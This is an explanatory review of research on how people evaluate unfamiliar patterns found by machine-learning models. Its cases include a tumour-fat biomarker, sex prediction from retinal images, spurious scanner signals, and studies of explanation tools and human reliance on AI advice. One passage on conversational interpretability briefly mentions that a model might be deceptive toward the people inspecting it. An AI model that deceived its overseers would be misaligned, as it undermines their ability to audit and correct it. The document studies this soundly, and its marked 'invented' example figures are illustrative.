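The best evidence that a model's discovery is real comes from people who were not using the model. Pathologists had independently described a feature called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells directly. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, by the researchers who introduced SARIFA, counts a colorectal tumour as positive if at least five of its cells touch fat. It calls the model's feature "very similar but not identical" and notes that both reports appeared in the same year. *Converging deep learning and human-observed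 tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features in detail and finds striking similarities. A quirk of one model's training data would be unlikely to match a feature pathologists had found with a microscope.

A tumour that has grown deeper into the bowel wall is more likely to reach fat, so the tumour-adipose feature might only be a sign of depth. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* provides some evidence against this. In deeper tumours, its deep-learning model linked a related feature, inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells, to the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes. Brockmoeller and colleagues had already found inflamed fat to be predictive in shallower tumours, so depth alone does not explain the link. However, inflamed fat contains fewer tumour cells than the tumour-adipose feature, so this evidence supports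 the original finding without exactly replicating it.

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis of studies of the version that people observed, finds that contact between tumour and fat predicts a worse outcome. It also reports that in work on the version the model found, patients with widespread contact did worse than those with a little. Pathologists still score SARIFA only as present or absent, so the model may have revealed a difference in degree that their method leaves out.

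All the studies in the meta-analysis were retrospective, meaning researchers looked back at patients whose outcomes had already occurred. They show that the feature helps predict how patients will do, but not whether patients live longer when doctors use it to choose treatment. The feature is useful so far because trained pathologists can judge it on the slides they already make, without extra staining, and because it has raised new questions about how tumours use fat.

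### A signal in the retina that doctors could not name

Sometimes a prediction passes every test on new data, but people still cannot say what it is based on. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a deep network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Perception tests suggest that ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

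It was reasonable to doubt that a model could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, and in 2020 *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other teams have since found the same kind of signal. Korot and colleagues, clinicians who wrote no code, trained a model on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a more varied group of hospital patients and reported an AUC of only 0.80. The signal is real, but its strength depends on which people are photographed.

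Korot and colleagues also tested their model on 252 photographs from a different hospital, where its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from diseased eyes. The model was right 85.4% of the time in healthy eyes, nearly as often as in the original data, but only 69.4% of the time in eyes where disease affected the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on the fovea. The inference is reasonable, but people with foveal disease may also differ in other ways, such as age or the quality of their photographs. Doctors also learn only where to look from this finding, as they would from a heat map.

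Researchers have recovered part of the signal by starting from features that already had names. The team behind *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* had earlier combined measurements of blood vessels, colour and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In young adults, these gave an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas had more green and blue in them and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. By the calculation that Ludwig and Mullainathan used for faces, this is

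(0.779 − 0.5) / (0.93 − 0.5) ≈ 65%

of the signal in the UK Biobank model. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people. It also does not show that the deep network uses these measurements, since several sets of features may predict the same thing.

Predicting a patient's sex from a photograph has little practical value when the clinic has it on record. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes the clinical usefulness of Korot's model as unclear. The result has mainly been useful for raising the question of how male and female eyes differ. The diabetic retinopathy study mentioned above took that question further by using a model that tells the sexes apart to look for differences in how the disease appears. Its model did well with few training images, which may mean that diseased retinas contain extra differences between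 the sexes. This is still only a suggestion, because accuracy depends on many things besides the number of images.

### X-ray models that read the scanner

The retina models might have been relying on something outside the eye, as some other medical models have relied on something outside the patient's body. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues of a model that detected hip fractures based partly on which type of scanner had produced the X-ray.

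A check on fresh data can fail to expose a false discovery. Suppose a hospital scans emergency patients on one machine and clinic patients on another. Of 100 emergency patients, 60 have a fracture, and of 100 clinic patients, 10 do. A model that recognises only the machine could predict a fracture for every emergency patient and none for the clinic patients. It would be right 60 + 90 = 150 times out of 200, or 75% of the time, and would score about the same on new scans from the same hospital.

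In the original hospital's data, the fault appears only when someone compares patients scanned on the same machine, because the model gives them all the same answer. That comparison is simple once someone suspects the machine. Testing the model at a different hospital could reveal the problem even if nobody suspected anything, but only if that hospital used its machines differently. If it also sent its emergency patients to the same type of scanner, the false pattern would replicate.

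### Signals that nobody suspects

Explanations may help people work out what flaws to suspect in a model. In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves partly by the snow behind them. But people can easily see that snow is not part of a wolf, and Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help when the user does not know what the flaw might be.

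Researchers created flawed models on purpose. For example, they took hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age and added a hospital's tag to every image from a child who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group. To confirm this, the researchers added the tag to other images and counted how often the model's answer changed to "before puberty". They classed a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if less than 10%. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

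Heat maps usually marked the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images containing it. The maps were much less useful for the blurred background, which covers a wide area and has no clear outline. They also often marked the tag when the model did not use it, so a user who checks a suspicion with a heat map can become convinced of it even though it is wrong.

To test whether heat maps could reveal a flaw that nobody suspects, the researchers compared maps from the flawed and sound models on ordinary images without the tag. They conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods gave similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which on the researchers' own scale means that the two models' maps were only weakly similar. The maps did differ, but an engineer who had only the flawed model could not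 make the comparison, and even with both models she would not know which difference mattered.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It presents a way to score how well any type of explanation can reveal unknown spurious signals, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. This does not settle whether people can use those explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The explanations included heat maps, concept scores (which measure how much the model depends on an idea the user specifies), and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median answers.

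| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed model had been warned and shown concept scores. These scores can expose a hospital tag only if someone already suspects the tag and tests for it. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise the failures to reject the flawed model, but the explanations also had some benefit. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's median rating by a point and left the sound model's unchanged. They made people hesitate, which would be useful if it led someone to run a further test.

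### Noticing something odd and going ahead anyway

Even professionals who hesitate do not always test further. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for faults in a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two common explanation tools. One draws the curves of an additive model like the pneumonia model, and the other calculates how much each feature contributed to a more complex model's predictions.

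The researchers had planted faults in the data like those other data scientists had described from their own work. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced age with the average, 38, as an analyst might do with missing values. This made predicted income spike at age 38.

| Fault | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same kind of job listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
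| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |

The researchers asked questions that hinted at the faults. For the spike, they asked directly about the relationship between age and income, but most participants still missed the problem. Participants did much better when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which they could answer without reading a graph.

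Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed that parts of it looked suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants trusted the tools simply because they produced graphs and were publicly available.

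The spike at 38 resembles the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model, which Caruana and colleagues had treated as reasons to examine the data. Whether an odd pattern leads to a check seems to depend on both the viewer's habits and how clearly the tool displays the pattern. Ludwig and Mullainathan reduced this dependence by having separate groups with no stake in the answer do the naming, sorting and rating.

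### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes skip most of these steps, such as looking for a hidden cause or testing the result at a second hospital. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every line follows from the ones before it. If the proof passes, readers can know that the conclusion holds even if they find the argument implausible or can't follow it.

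Even when a program has checked a formal proof, the reader has to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. The program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, for instance if a definition leaves out the difficult cases. A proof written only in prose has no such check, so other mathematicians have to read it. The same model could produce both kinds, so a formal proof of one result is no reason to accept an unchecked proof of another.

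## Ways of presenting unfamiliar findings

A reader can accept a machine-checked proof without judging the argument, but most unfamiliar patterns come without that guarantee. The way a system presents them can therefore affect whether people dismiss a discovery or accept an error. Designers' proposals range from removing unfamiliar patterns to giving them new names. Most of the experiments used tasks in which people already had some idea of what a good reason looks like, so the results may not carry over to patterns that nobody knows.

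### Making the model fit expectations

One approach is to prevent strange patterns from appearing. Vallon and colleagues built clinical expectations into a model that predicted whether a patient with prostate cancer would be alive ten years after treatment. They used the records of 85,432 American patients who had surgery or radiotherapy. Without restrictions, the model learned some curves that made no clinical sense. For example, predicted survival sometimes rose as the tumour's stage became more advanced.

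The researchers asked five clinicians which features should always lower the chance of survival as they increase. They settled on nine of the model's 23 features, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. They then retrained the model under the condition that, for each of these features xⱼ,

g(xⱼ + δ, other features) ≤ g(xⱼ, other features) for every δ > 0

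where g is the predicted chance of survival. Both versions had an AUC of 0.77. The restricted model was more accurate when it had only 100 or 200 patients to learn from, and with more patients the two were equally accurate. Restrictions that contradicted the clinicians made the model less accurate. Pazzani and colleagues had found much the same with their dementia rules.

Six clinicians then compared the two models' explanations for 36 patients each. For each patient, they saw two bar charts of the features that had counted most and chose which prediction was better, without knowing how the models differed. Clinicians chose the restricted model more often when the two explanations were further apart, with the odds rising by about 34% for each extra unit of difference (p = 0.031). Only one clinician judged each patient, and no clinician made a treatment decision, so the experiment can't show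 whether the restrictions lead to better care.

Because the two models are equally accurate, a hospital loses nothing measurable by restricting the model, but it also cannot use overall accuracy to decide which version of a disputed curve is right. The two models continued to disagree about individual patients even with thousands of training cases. Some of the odd curves may come from how the researchers selected patients, since they had to drop living patients with less than ten years of follow-up but kept everyone who had died within ten years. Other odd curves could be real. The restricted model removes both kinds for the nine features, and the clinicians would never learn that the data had shown the opposite pattern. A team could avoid this by using the restricted model for decisions and giving researchers a list of the places where the unrestricted one disagrees.

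Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, changed what the user sees rather than the model. Participants used a model's prediction and ten words highlighted by LIME to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of these words, such as "this" and "movie", seemed irrelevant to readers. The researchers collected people's opinions about which words matter, trained a second model to predict those opinions for new reviews, and greyed out the words it classed as irrelevant.

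The model's predictions were wrong for half of the reviews, by design. In one comparison, each participant saw a random selection of reviews:

| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from people rejecting more wrong predictions. However, there was no significant improvement in two other comparisons, in which everyone saw the same 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reviews, because many of the mistakes fell on two of them. The evidence for the benefit therefore comes from one comparison with about 40 people in each group.

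People also felt that they understood the model better when some words were grey, although the grey made part of what the model had used less visible. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this made the explanation less faithful. They greyed the words out because hiding them would have lost even more information about the model.

Readers of film reviews know which words express an opinion. The same method would probably grey out "Chicago" if it were applied to fake hotel reviews. Lai and colleagues describe, but did not test, an opposite setting for people looking for new knowledge, which would emphasise the features a user finds surprising. A sales analyst, for instance, would first say which features she knows least about. They add that the model's process should be verifiably correct before anyone uses this setting to learn from the model.

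### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that systems stop recommending answers and instead give users the evidence for and against each of several answers they are considering. This could help with users' habit of reading an explanation only after they disagree with a recommendation, because there would be no recommendation to agree with. For an unfamiliar pattern, the possible answers would be its possible causes. For example, a display of the jump in pneumonia risk at 86 could list the evidence that doctors treat patients over 85 differently beside the evidence that the jump is an artefact.

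A simple list of points on each side can make a well-supported pattern look as doubtful as a weak one. According to Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, Miller's proposal builds on earlier work that used the "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly each point counts. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the weight is

w = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

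A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether h is true, their weights simply add up. The earlier invented example of a discovery task works out as follows:

| Evidence that the learning is real | Weight |
|---|---|
| Belief of 0.70 before the explanation | +0.85 |
| The explanation shows an unfamiliar pattern | −0.29 |
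| The pattern passes a check on fresh data | +2.20 |
| Total | +2.76, a belief of 0.94 |

A list without weights would show one point against the pattern and one in its favour. The weights show that passing the check counts more than seven times as much as the pattern's strangeness. But someone has to estimate the weights, and a display with bad estimates would be more misleading than one with no weights.

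The experiments so far have not tested Miller's full proposal, because participants still saw the model's recommendation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a version in which the system asked people to compare their own reasons for a decision with the model's. Adding these prompts did not significantly improve trust or reliance. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

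Withholding the recommendation also has a drawback when the model is better at the task than the user, as in the fake-review experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. A user who sees only a list of evidence might do worse than one who copies the model's answer, and this is most likely in discovery tasks.

### Showing the evidence itself

The system still selects the arguments it lists, and a user can check that selection only if she can see what it is based on. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false. Participants saw its verdict, a percentage for its certainty, and two boxes that opened the documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw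 an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The neurologists and doctors in the earlier experiments had no such option. People used 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

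Participants also read the evidence. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the experiment with the assistant Theta, by contrast, most participants never followed a link. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents on the same page helped, though people may also take more care when checking facts. Participants used written explanations as a partial substitute for the documents. The group without an explanation opened all the evidence more often (83%) than the groups given an explanation of the verdict (57%) or of the uncertainty (55%).

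Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so we can't tell how much the documents improved people's decisions. Participants received a fixed payment, so asking for more research didn't reduce their pay. A newsroom or hospital would have to spend time on each request, and people there might accept more wrong verdicts to save that time.

In 58% of cases, participants had not come across the claim before. They were about as likely to use the AI's verdict on these claims as on familiar ones. But the published breakdown by familiarity combines correct and wrong verdicts, so it does not show whether people were equally good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The claims also differ from unfamiliar patterns in a model because a document could often settle them. One document on windmills stated that a turbine on a good site could generate as much energy as was used to build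 it in three years or less. For the word "Chicago", the nearest equivalent to such a document would be a set of reviews whose origin is known.

The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge reliability anyway, often by looking for statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the sources were unnamed. Showing percentages alongside an unfamiliar pattern could therefore make it more convincing without giving people a good reason to believe it.

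### Questioning the model

A fixed display cannot answer a question that its designer did not expect. He and colleagues tested whether it helps to let people ask. Their 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw no explanation. The others could find out which features had counted most, how a feature affected predictions in general, what steps had led to the prediction, what change would reverse it, and what the AI would predict for an altered application. They did this in one of four ways:

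- A dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation.
- A conversation in which they chose questions from buttons and menus.
- The same conversation with prompts about their own reasons, the version inspired by Miller.
- A free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4.

As before, S shows how often people switched to correct advice, and K how often they kept a correct answer against wrong advice.

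| What participants used | S | K | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Conversation with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Conversation with prompts | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Free conversation | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Free conversation, the most flexible and slowest format, had the worst result. The differences in final accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059), and every group did worse on average than the AI alone.

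One figure for the prediction-only group looks odd. These participants switched in 31% of all disagreements, but the table implies that they switched to correct advice 35% of the time and to wrong advice 43% of the time. The overall rate would normally fall between the two. The study may have scored participants as zero for a kind of disagreement they never faced, which would make S and K too low. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing the AI, so this should affect all groups about equally, and the large differences in K should remain.

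The paper's abstract reports that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the main test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two button-based conversations in how well people felt they understood the AI. People who had the free conversation were significantly worse than the other three groups given explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the AI. He and colleagues think the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning that people believed they understood the system better than they did. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not measure it directly.

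Chen and colleagues' theory offers another reason, which is that asking more questions about the model's rule, g, does not reveal the model's errors to someone who knows little about lending. Participants could get answers only about g, not about how many similar applicants had repaid their loans. It might be more useful to let people ask how often a pattern held among past applicants, or request cases in which it failed, but He and colleagues did not include such questions.

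Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero chess study, and colleagues propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that a language model should act as a teacher in conversation. It would keep track of what users know, adapt its explanations to their responses, and try to teach them ideas that people do not yet have. A grandmaster who did not understand the purpose of a bishop move could then ask about it, which the chess study did not allow.

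The proposal describes some important limits of this approach. A conversation covers less of the model than a full inspection would, and it suits high-stakes safety work badly if the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate because each user's replies change what the model teaches. A more basic worry is that fluent conversation made people follow wrong advice more often in the loan experiment. Anyone testing a teaching model would need to have users solve new problems without its help, as Michie's criterion requires, and include some false patterns in the teaching to see whether users learn those just as readily.

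### Adapting to trust and answering first

A presentation that suits someone who distrusts a system may not suit someone who accepts everything it recommends. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a system that changes its behaviour according to the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

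The doctors' trust affected how they treated the next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The researchers therefore had the system give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance.

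The link between trust and reliance is less clear in the fact-checking study. Warren and colleagues report that, overall, people who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), but that the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. The groups had almost the same average trust, so the two results are very unlikely to both be right.

This approach requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask participants about their trust after every problem, because they could not predict low or high trust accurately enough from behaviour. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which helped them adjust their trust. A doctor using a model that predicts ten-year survival might wait ten years for the same feedback.

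A system that adapts to trust also has no measure of whether its advice is right. If a doctor has little trust in the model because it showed her the asthma rule, the system would respond with more arguments for the rule. Varying which evidence the user sees first would be safer. A sceptical user could start with the results on fresh data, and a convinced one with the causes that nobody has ruled out. None of the experiments covered here has tested this.

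Another way to make people think before they accept advice is to have them commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this among other "cognitive forcing" techniques in *To Trust or to Think*, and He and colleagues report that such techniques reduced overreliance. In the loan experiment, however, everyone gave an answer, three reasons for it and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's prediction, and many still gave up correct answers. Everyone in the trust experiment also answered first, so neither experiment measured what difference this made.

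People could commit to a prediction about an unfamiliar pattern before they see it. For example, a doctor might predict whether a model's curve for asthma will show a higher or lower risk of death. Comparing her prediction with the curve would show whether the pattern surprised her, even if she later found a reason for it. Such predictions would also help identify which patterns are new to experts. But people who commit to a prediction may defend it, which would make a true but surprising pattern even harder to accept.

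### New names for new patterns

When people describe a new pattern in familiar words, they may assume they already know what it is. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no good equivalent in ordinary language. They propose inventing words for these concepts. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

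They demonstrated part of the idea with a language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show people teaching a word to a machine, but not that people can learn a word for an idea that only the machine has.

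The research on tumours and mug shots gives some idea of how the names given to a model's patterns affect people. "Tumour-adipose feature" was a new name for a group of image patches, and even people without training in anatomic pathology could recognise the feature. "Well-groomed" was an everyday description that captured only a small part of what the model had detected. The comparison is rough, because the tumour feature was a visible group of patches from the start and the researchers measured success differently. But someone who hears "well-groomed" will think she knows what the model responds to, while someone who hears an unfamiliar term has to look at examples.

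A new name also makes a pattern sound established. In the pneumonia model, the fall in risk after the age of 100 is probably noise. If someone called it the "centenarian effect", doctors might start looking for its cause. A name should therefore come with examples of the pattern, similar cases without it, and a statement of whether anyone has confirmed it. New names take time to learn, so they are practical only for patterns people will meet repeatedly.

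### A display for one unfamiliar pattern

The following display illustrates how some of these approaches could work together. It is about the word "Chicago" in a review that the linear model labelled as fake. The display combines real facts about the model and the origin of the reviews with made-up entries, which are marked "invented".

| Question | What the user would see | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
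| What did the model use? | The word "Chicago" counts towards "fake". The model adds up the weights of words, so this is part of its actual calculation. | Partly. Red and green highlights helped people to detect fake reviews. |
| Is the pattern known? | No published guideline mentions it (invented). A possible reason is that people who imagine a stay name the city instead of particular places. | No. |
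| How did it do on fresh data? | In 400 new reviews of the same hotels, half of them fake, the word appeared in 90 fakes and 45 genuine reviews (invented). There are no results for other cities. | Only in related forms, such as similar cases with known outcomes. |
| Which hidden causes has someone checked? | The length of the review and the choice of hotel do not explain the difference (invented). All the fakes came from paid online workers, so their way of writing might. | No. |
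| What would refute it? | The word is no more common in fakes by other writers than in genuine reviews of the same hotels. | No. |

The third row lets a reader work out how well the word "Chicago" separates fake reviews from genuine ones. It appears in 45% of the fakes and 22.5% of the genuine reviews, a difference of 22.5 percentage points (95% interval about 13.5 to 31.5). Of the 135 reviews that contain it, 90 are fake, or 67%. Someone who labeled reviews fake if they contained the word and genuine if they didn't would be right about 245 of the 400, or 61%. The pattern would be real in this data but weak on its own, so a mention of Chicago is not enough reason to reject a review.

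The fourth and fifth rows show her where to be careful. If she works for a website that receives fake reviews from professional writers, she can see that nobody has ruled out the explanation that matters most to her. She can also see which new reviews would settle the question. The display could include the button from the fact-checking study, which would let her ask for more research instead of accepting or rejecting the verdict.

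Other experiments give mixed evidence on how people would use these rows. In the dog-breed classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning combined with concept scores worked best, which suggests that naming a specific suspicion can help. But in the fake-review experiments, adding a statement of the model's overall accuracy to the coloured highlights made no significant difference, so people may also ignore a figure for a single pattern. They may even trust the display because it looks thorough. A fair test would show some participants an equally neat display for a false pattern, with a serious hidden cause listed as unchecked, and see whether they notice it.

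The display would also take a lot of work to produce. A program can fill in the first row for every prediction, but the other rows require new data and someone who knows which causes to suspect. A model with thousands of word weights would need thousands of these checks. Developers would have to choose which patterns to check, perhaps starting with those that change many decisions and that the model's users say they did not expect.
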